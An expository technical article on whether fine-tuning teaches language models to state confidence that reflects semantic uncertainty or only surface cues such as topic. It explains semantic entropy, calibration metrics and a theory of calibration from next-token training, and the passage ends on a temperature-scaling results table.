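# Do fine-tuned language models learn semantic uncertainty or only surface confidence?

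## Semantic uncertainty, stated confidence and the rival explanations

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. When people use one to answer questions, its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence beside its answer, such as "Canberra, 80%" or "Canberra (high confidence)". Without special training, these stated confidences are often useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and was right on 57.2%.

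Fine-tuning can bring a language model's stated confidence closer to how often its answers are right. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3, but it has remained unclear what such training teaches. The model may learn to report its semantic uncertainty, so that its stated confidence depends on how its probability is spread over the possible meanings of its answer, with different wordings of the same meaning counted together. Or it may learn only which number tends to follow which kind of question.

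### How a model yields a distribution over answers

Models read and write tokens, pieces of text that often run to three or four characters. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ gives the probability of that exact string:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

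Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. For each question, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible strings. The number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so researchers sample from the distribution because they can't list it in full. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker. Running the program again with a new random seed gives another answer to the same question.

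A model's sampled answers depend on a setting called the temperature. At temperature $T$, the program draws each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.84 and 0.16. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample at temperature 1 after discarding the least likely tokens, and draw one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, had found that 0.5 worked best for predicting errors. Any claim about "the model's uncertainty" therefore depends on the sampling rule as well as the model, and a stated confidence could match the spread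 of answers at one temperature but not at another.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Pre-training comes before it and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token of ordinary text well. The result is a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model to follow instructions, and a researcher can fine-tune it once more to state confidence. In the supervised version each example holds a question, an answer and a target confidence, and the training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to lower

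$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i}, x)$$

where the $t_i$ are the tokens of the target text. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. Reinforcement learning drops the target text and gives a score to whatever the model wrote.

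The dispute arises because, in both kinds of training, the loss or score depends on the confidence the model prints but not on how the network computed it. Using any property of the question, the answer or the network's internal state that helps predict the right label will therefore improve the result.

This holds even when the labels are semantic by construction. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) draw 100 answers per question from the model, merge the equivalent ones, convert each answer's share into a probability of being right, and train the model to append one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They conclude that the method teaches semantic rather than lexical uncertainty, since the labels come from merged answers and not from token probabilities. That conclusion needs further support, because in training the label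 is just a phrase to predict, and the model may have simpler ways to predict it than representing what the hundred samples would have been.

### Grouping answers by meaning

String probabilities mix up doubt about the answer with indifference about its wording. A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, not uncertain in any way that matters. The remedy is to count meanings. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, give the tidiest notation for it: for each question there is a function that assigns every possible answer string exactly one meaning, and so cuts the set of strings into non-overlapping groups. Each group is a semantic cluster $c$, and its probability is the sum over its members:

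$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning, using two-way entailment. Two answers mean the same thing if each logically implies the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris." A smaller language model, trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, judges each pair in both directions. The program takes each answer in turn, compares it with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches. To check this method, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found the classifier right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage.

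The remaining errors are systematic. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of a television service, to which some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The program put these into separate clusters and so counted a consistent model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives similar cases, including two correct lists of the traits of mammals that fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs". That paper instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) builds clusters from the distances between them. It isn't obvious that this helps much. When *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment and embedding methods with a human's groupings, the agreement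 scores for both ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the measure, where 1 is a perfect match. In the experimental literature, "semantic uncertainty" means uncertainty over clusters produced by an imperfect program.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets these answers:

| Meaning | Strings sampled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" 3 times, "It's Canberra" 2, "The capital is Canberra" 2 | 0.7 |
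| Sydney | "Sydney" 2 | 0.2 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" 1 | 0.1 |

The most frequent string has a share of only 0.3. The most frequent meaning has 0.7, and this is the model's semantic confidence: the share of its sampled answers that fall in the largest cluster. Semantic entropy describes the whole spread in one number. It is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities over clusters,

$$H = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

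which is 0 when every answer means the same and grows as the answers scatter. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Over the five strings, with shares 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.56 nats. Over the three meanings it is $0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$. Roughly half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

On another question, the model's answers might split 0.7 to 0.3 between two meanings. Semantic confidence would again be 0.7, but the entropy would be 0.61 nats. A model that prints "70%" in both cases could be perfectly calibrated, but the number would not show whether there were one or two rival answers. Different distributions can also have the same entropy, so training a model to predict either number leaves out most of the structure of the distribution over meanings.

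Such figures are noisy when they rest on ten samples, and papers compute them with different formulas. A meaning with a true probability of 0.7 turns up five times or fewer in about 15% of sets of ten, and nine or ten times in another 15%. A meaning that never appears in the samples adds nothing to an entropy computed from counts. Ciosek and colleagues reduce the noise by also using the probabilities of the sampled strings, since a meaning must be at least as probable as its sampled strings combined. Their method detects errors equally well with 59% of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, or by its share of the samples when probabilities are unavailable, while Kuhn and colleagues take an unweighted average of $-\log p$ over the clusters found. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the unweighted average is 1.42 nats and the weighted one is 0.80, so entropies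 from different papers are not always comparable.

Low semantic entropy also does not guarantee that an answer is true. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", the entropy would have been 0 and the answer would still have been wrong. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claims to confabulations, which are errors that change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time.

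### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers that get 70%, 70% are right. Write $C$ for the confidence and let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the standard condition

$$\mathbb{E}(Y - C \mid C) = 0$$

and apply it to semantic confidence, with $Y$ recording whether the largest cluster is the right one. Stated confidence usually refers to something slightly different, the particular answer that the model has printed. If the model in the Australian example happens to print "Sydney", the matching share is 0.2 and not 0.7.

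Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from calibration. The evaluator sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

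$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, a model that answers 65% of questions correctly and states 65% confidence every time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Cacioli got nearly the opposite result by fine-tuning Gemma on targets from its own repeated samples. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. Its AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but its confidence was off by about 18 points at both levels.

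The spread of a model's answers over meanings carries information about its errors. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over token sequences. A model could learn from this information, but these results don't show whether confidence training makes use of it.

### Three explanations of what the training teaches

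The lookup explanation holds that the trained model has learned which confidence level goes with which topic, format or apparent difficulty. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make the best case for it in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They separate question-side information, which anyone could get from reading the question, from model-side information, such as whether this particular model has learned the fact. They find that question-side cues are strong. On one standard set of factual questions, results for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B varied so much by domain that the rates were skewed towards 0 or 1. Format also matters, because guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time and an open question almost never.

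In the strongest version of this explanation, a network can learn finer distinctions than a table of topics would hold. Thousands of labelled examples can teach it how often models like it fail on questions with obscure names, rare dates or awkward units. Its confidence would then be calibrated, vary from question to question and survive a modest change of subject. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, note that people also report low confidence on questions that look hard, whatever they know about them. Confidence of this kind is still a lookup, because an outsider with the question and the model's track record could produce the same number.

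The readout explanation is that the network already holds a signal about whether its answer is correct, and training connects that signal to the words it prints. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to predict whether an answer is right from the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Cacioli trained probes on Gemma before any confidence training and got an AUROC of 0.805 from the last layer and 0.837 from a middle one, while the printed confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. After training, the printed confidence reached 0.774, not far below the probe. If the signal was already there, that would help explain why 2,000 examples and a small LoRA correction were enough.

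In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) find that a model forms a representation of confidence alongside its answer, before anything has called for a number, and retrieves it when it writes the confidence. This representation also accounts for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not explain. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats stated confidence as separate from internal confidence, with its own patterns, and reports that prompting a model to reflect its internal probabilities does not by itself make the stated number track them. Without training, the connection between internal and stated confidence can evidently be poor, which fits the readout explanation quite well because training could then improve that connection. The probe evidence is weaker because hidden states also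 encode the topic of the question, so a probe that predicts correctness may itself be a lookup based on topic.

The distribution explanation makes the stronger claim that the model represents how its probability is spread over distinct meanings, and that its confidence depends on that spread. On this account, its confidence in Canberra is 70% because Sydney and Melbourne hold the rest of the probability. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct support. Its probes predict whether semantic entropy will be high or low from a hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) finds that frontier models released since early 2024 have a limited, context-dependent ability to anticipate which answers they would give. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues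 links good calibration over meanings in base models to an ability to predict, before writing, which kind of answer they will give.

If this explanation is right, paraphrases of an answer would get the same confidence without extra training because they belong to the same cluster, and confidence would fall when a rival answer became more plausible. But the explanation makes two claims, that the representation exists and that the stated confidence depends on it, and most of the evidence concerns only the first. Even that evidence is inconclusive, because a probe that separates high entropy from low recovers one bit about the spread of answers and does not recover their meanings. The same probe would also work if the model represented only a single scalar for "this will probably go wrong", since that scalar would correlate with entropy.

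More than one of these explanations could hold at once. In the readout explanation, the network might compute the correctness signal from the spread over meanings, from the topic, or from both. Whatever the source, the model learns by association to map the signal to the characters "80%". A trained model could start from the usual accuracy for chemistry questions and adjust up or down according to how firmly the particular fact is stored. The useful question is how much of a given model's confidence on given questions each explanation accounts for.

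### Good scores fit every explanation

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 chemistry questions and gets 40 right. It prints "90%" after every geography answer and "40%" after every chemistry answer, so its stated confidence depends only on the subject of the question.

The model's ECE is 0, because each bin's accuracy equals its stated confidence. To compute AUROC, we pair each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. In 5,400 of them, the right answer is from geography and the wrong one from chemistry, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 3,300, both answers come from the same topic and tie, which counts as half. In the remaining 400, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore $(5400 + 1650)/9100$, or about 0.775. Within either topic, every pair ties and the AUROC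 is 0.5, so despite the model's perfect calibration and respectable overall ranking, its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones on a single topic.

Park and colleagues interpret an AUROC above 0.7 as moderate to high ability to tell known from unknown. The topic-only model exceeds 0.7, and its AUROC matches, almost to the third decimal, the 0.774 that Cacioli measured in the trained Gemma. The match is a coincidence and is not evidence that Gemma learned topics. But because a model can reach this AUROC using topic alone, the figure does little to establish whether Gemma can tell known from unknown.

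Better statistics do not remove the difficulty by themselves. Park and colleagues warn that a model which answers 90% of questions correctly can reach 90% agreement between its self-reports and its results just by always claiming to know. They turn to a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the hit rate is the share of right answers that the model claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it claimed to know. Always claiming to know earns nothing here. Let the topic-only model claim to know all of geography and none of chemistry, though, and its hit rate is 90/130 and its false alarm rate 10/70, for a $d'$ of about 1.57. The best value in the main comparison of Park and colleagues, which includes several proprietary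 models, is 1.02. The invented gap between the two topics is wider than most real test sets would contain, so the comparison flatters the topic-only model. Still, $d'$ corrects for a general bias towards "yes" and does nothing about shortcuts through the topic, which is presumably why the same authors also test on other datasets and on invented facts.

Pooled scores can also hide real progress. Suppose the model improves on geography alone. It now prints "95%" on 80 questions, of which it gets 76 right, and "70%" on the other 20, of which it gets 14 right. ECE is still 0. Within geography, AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.72, so the model now has some information about individual answers. The pooled AUROC rises only from 0.775 to 0.797, a change that many evaluators would attribute to noise.

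Seo and colleagues propose estimating what question-side information achieves alone and subtracting it from the total. This gives the right result for the original topic-only model, since all of its 0.775 comes from question-side information. But the subtraction assumes that the contributions of the two kinds of information add up, which is doubtful when they overlap. A model often has weaker internal signals on subjects it knows less about. The correction is useful but rough, and telling the explanations apart requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

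### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Lookup | Readout | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training targets | Ranking drops to chance, but shuffling inside each topic costs nothing | Ranking drops to chance, and shuffling inside each topic removes the ranking there | Ranking drops to chance, and shuffling inside each topic removes the ranking there |
| Ranking within a topic | AUROC of 0.5 once format and apparent difficulty are equal too | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5, in step with the spread of sampled answers |
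| Transfer | Fails where the old cues no longer go with accuracy | Holds as far as the correctness signal does | Holds where the spread over meanings still tracks accuracy |
| Rewording an answer | No change, since the question is the same | Possible change, since nothing ties the signal to meaning | No change, unless the meaning changes too |
| Naming the competing answers | No link between confidence and the rivals | No need for the rivals to be available | Rivals named with roughly the right shares, and lower confidence as those shares grow |
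| Intervening on hidden states | Editing the represented topic moves confidence | Editing the correctness signal moves confidence and can leave the answers alone | Moving probability between meanings moves confidence |

Shuffling the confidence targets is the most common control and the weakest. Cacioli trained a second copy of Gemma on the same questions and answers with the confidence targets randomly reassigned. Both copies fitted their training data about equally well, but on new questions the copy with real targets had an AUROC of 0.774 and the shuffled copy 0.501. This rules out the idea that training on any confidence labels would have produced the gain. However, a model that learned only the average confidence for each topic would also pass this test, because a full shuffle also destroys the link between topic and target. Shuffling targets only within each topic would be a stronger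 test because it keeps the topic averages and scrambles only what distinguishes questions on the same topic.

Ranking within a topic bears directly on the lookup explanation, provided the questions are grouped appropriately. Cacioli also looked for ranking within bands of difficulty and did not find it. But those bands were based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, the same quantity that the training targets encoded. Holding that quantity fixed removes most of the variation a readout could use, so the null result is only weak evidence against the readout explanation. Grouping by subject or question type preserves the model-side differences.

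Transfer results are similarly ambiguous. A model that looks up its confidence from surface cues can still transfer to some extent, because cues such as rare names suggest difficulty in every subject. A failure to transfer isn't conclusive either, since a signal that tracks correctness may be specific to one kind of task.

The lookup and distribution explanations both predict that confidence will stay the same when an answer is reworded, so a model that gives "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" the same confidence has not yet shown that it recognizes they mean the same thing. The experiment also needs a second condition that keeps the question and format fixed but changes the answer's meaning. If "Sydney" then gets the same 70% as "Canberra", the confidence depends on the question, not on the answer.

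The naming test comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowing one's own uncertainty. *SelfReflect* (2025) proposes that a model should be able to write, for example, that it is 75% sure of Paris but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. The paper scores how faithfully such a summary matches the answers the model would have produced. A high score would show that the model can report its distribution of answers, but not that its stated confidence depends on that distribution, because it could list plausible rival cities from general knowledge and get its "75%" elsewhere. A low score would not rule out that dependence, because the model might use the distribution without being able to put it into words.

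Only interventions can test whether stated confidence depends on an internal state. Kumaran and colleagues add vectors to hidden states, copy states from one run into another, overwrite them with noise, and block the paths by which later positions receive information from earlier ones. If the stated confidence then changes, the altered state was part of its cause. But it is hard to alter one thing at a time. An edit meant to strengthen "Sydney" as a rival answer may also disturb the topic or the general correctness signal, and a fall in confidence would then fit all three columns of the table.

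## Theory: when next-token training makes a model calibrated over meanings

Pre-training scores a language model only on the probability it gives the next token, with no labels for meaning or confidence. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues (released November 2025, published at ICLR 2026) found that base models are often well calibrated over meanings, and they proposed a theory of why this happens and when it should fail. If the theory is right, a base model's answers already carry a usable confidence, and fine-tuning might only have to teach the model to state it.

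### From strings to classes

The theory uses a function $B$ that maps a question $x$ and an answer string $z$ to one of $K$ classes. In the semantic case the classes are meanings, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go to the same class, but the proofs allow any function, including one that sorts answers by their first letter. Applying $B$ to everything the model might write turns its distribution over strings into a distribution over classes, $\pi_x(k)$. When the classes are meanings, $\pi_x(k)$ is the cluster probability $p(c \mid x)$. The model's semantic confidence is then $\pi_x(k^*)$, where $k^*$ is the most probable class. This confidence is taken over the whole distribution, not estimated from samples. A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if it meets the usual condition, $\mathbb{E}(Y - C \mid C) = 0$, with $C = \pi_x(k^*)$ and $Y = 1$ when the reference answer falls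 in the top class.

The condition covers only the top class. A model that puts 70% on Canberra could split the other 30% quite wrongly between Sydney and Melbourne and still satisfy it. Nakkiran and colleagues chose this condition deliberately. They consider a stronger one that requires the probabilities of all the classes to be right, but argue that their mechanism can't achieve it when there are many classes. The theory therefore gives the distribution explanation only limited support.

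### Why miscalibration costs loss

Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. We can improve it simply by multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.643 on each question, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplication lowers the top class from 0.7 to 0.45 and leaves the rest at 0.3. Dividing both by their total of 0.75 gives 0.6 and 0.4. The wordings inside the class keep their relative probabilities.

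In 60% of cases the reference answer is in the top class, and its probability falls by the ratio 0.6/0.7. In the other 40% its probability rises by 0.4/0.3. The average change in cross-entropy loss per answer is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023 \text{ nats}$$

The loss has gone down, although it is still the ordinary loss on strings and includes no term for confidence.

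The general version allows a different correction at each confidence level. It multiplies the probability of each string in the top class by $e^{\tau(\pi_x(k^*))}$ before rescaling, where $\tau$ is any function from confidences to numbers between $-1$ and $1$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its expected loss, a property they call local loss optimality.

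The proof rests on a derivative. As the correction grows from zero, the loss initially changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(C)\,(C - Y)\bigr]$$

If the model is calibrated, the derivative is zero for every $\tau$, and because the loss is convex in the correction, no correction of any size can lower it. If the model is overconfident at some level, a $\tau$ that is negative at that level and zero elsewhere makes the derivative negative, so a small correction lowers the loss.

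Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the appendix gives a version with error bounds. For cross-entropy, it implies that an average gap of $\varepsilon$ between confidence and accuracy leaves at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats of avoidable loss per answer. A gap of 10 percentage points leaves at least 0.02 nats, close to the 0.023 in the example, while a gap of 2 points may leave as little as 0.0008. The pressure towards calibration weakens quickly as the gap shrinks, so the theory explains the absence of large gaps better than the absence of small ones.

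### What the network would have to compute

The correction applies to whole answers, but a model writes one token at a time. To make Canberra answers less likely overall, it has to start adjusting at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the corrected probability of each candidate token is proportional to its original probability times

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(v)} - 1\bigr)\,g$$

Here $v$ is the semantic confidence at the start, and $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes this token next.

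Suppose that $v$ is 0.7 and $e^{\tau(v)}$ is 0.643, as before. If the first token is "Canberra", the answer will almost certainly be Canberra, so $g$ is 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. For "Sydney", $g$ is 0 and the multiplier is 1. The token "The" could lead to any of the cities in the usual proportions, so $g$ is 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Canberra" loses a seventh of its probability, "Sydney" gains a third, and "The" does not change. If the model goes on to write "The capital is", the same rule corrects the probabilities at the next token, where the model names the city.

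The arithmetic is trivial once $v$ and $g$ are available. In the formal statement, a constant-depth circuit with width proportional to the number of classes can do it. The hard part is obtaining $v$ and $g$, which requires the model to predict which class its answer will fall into before generating it. It does not need to know which class is correct.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality is a theorem that holds for any model, any $B$ and any set of questions. The circuit result is also a theorem, but it concerns what a network could represent and does not establish whether training would find that representation.

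To extend this to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unmade. They take this idea from Błasiok and colleagues, who proved in a simpler setting that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks yields a model that those corrections can't improve. The assumption seems plausible to me only in its weak form, which is the form the theory needs. In that form, the model can be far from the best possible one as long as no easily learned improvement remains.

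The argument does not formally define "easily learned", but in practice Nakkiran and colleagues take it to mean that a small LoRA adapter could learn the correction. The theory also applies only if the questions resemble the training data and training stops before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. It therefore does not cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. Developers of language models watch held-out loss closely, whereas developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after it starts rising, which may be why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

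Together, these steps imply that a base model should be calibrated over meanings if, before it writes the first token, it can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. Researchers can test this condition. It should hold for direct answers to factual questions. It should often fail with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, because the model usually can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration to last once developers train the model on something other than cross-entropy.

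### The evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT models). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought. The full-sentence examples varied in phrasing so that models would word the same answer in many ways.

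They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Another model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the core answer from each sentence and, on the factual datasets, judged which answers meant the same. They then measured the calibration of the resulting semantic confidence with a smoothed version of ECE.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they gave short answers or full sentences. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Calibration error also did not correlate with accuracy. This fits the theory, since a weak model can be calibrated as long as its answers vary in meaning when it is likely to be wrong.

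Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Base models using chain of thought were underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 chains reach the right result and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the majority answer is correct, and if most questions go like this, accuracy will be close to 100%. The same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics datasets when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter alone can't explain the underconfidence.

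Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps isolate the effect of the training method: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In the sentence style, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because cross-entropy is a proper loss and the DPO objective is not. A proper loss has its lowest expected value when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

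This result comes from only one model family, though, and the two objectives were also used with different data. The November 2025 abstract attributes the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while the ICLR version attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. Neither wording quite fits the Mistral result, in which one kind of instruction tuning harmed calibration much less than another.

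### Can a model predict its own answers?

To test the condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to predict the base model's own distribution of answers on GSM8K. They sampled 50 answers to each question, reduced each answer to its final number, and trained the adapter to produce those numbers directly from the question. For the chain-of-thought style, the adapter had to predict the final number without writing out the reasoning. Each adapter's correction to the weights was a product of thin matrices with an inner dimension, or rank, of only 8. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with three answer styles each, for a total of 15 cases.

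The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL gap, between the model's actual distribution over answers $\pi_x$ and the adapter's prediction $q_x$, averaged over 2,000 held-out questions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_x \,\|\, q_x) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \pi_x}\bigl[-\log q_x(k)\bigr] - H(\pi_x)$$

The first term is the adapter's loss and the second is the model's semantic entropy. Subtracting the entropy matters because even an adapter that had learned the model's distribution exactly would have a high loss if the model's answers varied widely in meaning. A gap of zero means the adapter predicts that distribution perfectly. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can predict calibration on unlabelled questions.

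Cases with a small KL gap also had a small calibration error. Both were large for the chain-of-thought cases and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. The last case is the most interesting because it involves a base model answering without chain of thought. The simple rule that base models are calibrated when they answer directly would wrongly predict a small error there, while the KL gap correctly predicts a large one.

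Otherwise the correlation comes largely from the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers, which differ in many ways besides predictability. The short-answer cases are also an easy test, because the base model already replies with a bare number and the adapter mostly has to reproduce that. Fifteen cases on one dataset support the theory but don't rule out other reasons why long reasoning might disturb calibration.

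### What follows for fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, so it may preserve existing calibration, as it seems to have done in the Mistral comparison. But fine-tuning sets are small, and researchers may train on them several times. If held-out loss starts to rise, the model is no longer locally optimal, so the argument does not apply. Reward training has no such guarantee unless the reward favours honest probabilities.

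Nakkiran and colleagues don't study stated confidence, but their theorem extends to it because $B$ is arbitrary. Let $B$ ignore the answer and return only the confidence phrase that follows it. A model fine-tuned with cross-entropy should then become calibrated at predicting the phrases in its training targets. When it gives "high confidence" a probability of 70%, that phrase should be the target about 70% of the time. Whether answers marked "high confidence" are right as often as they should be depends instead on how the researcher made the targets.

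This result is compatible with the lookup explanation, since a model could be calibrated in this sense by predicting the phrases from the topic. The assumption about easy improvements favors the readout explanation. If the hidden states contain a signal that predicts the target better than the topic does, and a small adapter can learn to use it, then a model that relies on topic alone has missed an easy improvement. Cacioli's probes suggest that Gemma has such a signal. This argument is decent but not decisive, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples optimizes a model far less than pre-training does.

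Calibration over meanings is also limited evidence about representation, because a model can be calibrated over clusters of equivalent answers without representing the equivalence. An outside judge, rather than the base model, decides that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" mean the same. The model could select a city first and a wording afterwards. Any change in the city's probability would then carry over to all its wordings, so the cluster's total probability would be right without the network ever comparing two sentences. The theory is also not specific to meanings, since it predicts calibration over first letters too, provided that the model can predict the first letter of its answer.

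The LoRA test has a similar limit. It shows that a small amount of training can produce a predictor of the model's answers, but the adapter changes every linear layer and may add a computation that the base model never performed. The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues avoid this problem because they read hidden states without changing the model. However, neither method shows that the model's stated confidence depends on the information it uses.

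### How much a single temperature repairs

If instruction tuning damages calibration over meanings, it matters whether the underlying information is gone or only badly scaled. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, provide evidence on this. For each of three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they fitted one number, the sampling temperature, using a token-level loss on about 60,000 questions per dataset. They then chose among the fits using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, on 2,000 further questions.

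The experiments used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as well as SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The table gives the calibration error of semantic confidence over ten samples, calculated using bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

| Model | Dataset | Error at two fixed temperatures | Error at fitted temperature | Fitted temperature |
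|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.070 and 0.184 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.158 and 0.356 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 0.042 and 0.047 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.165 and 0.308 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.319 and 0.487 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SQuAD | 0.050 and 0.051 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| Ministral-8B | TriviaQA | 0.062 and 0.175 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
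| Ministral-8B | Natural Questions | 0.087 and 0.300 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| Ministral-8B | SQuAD | 0.060 and 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

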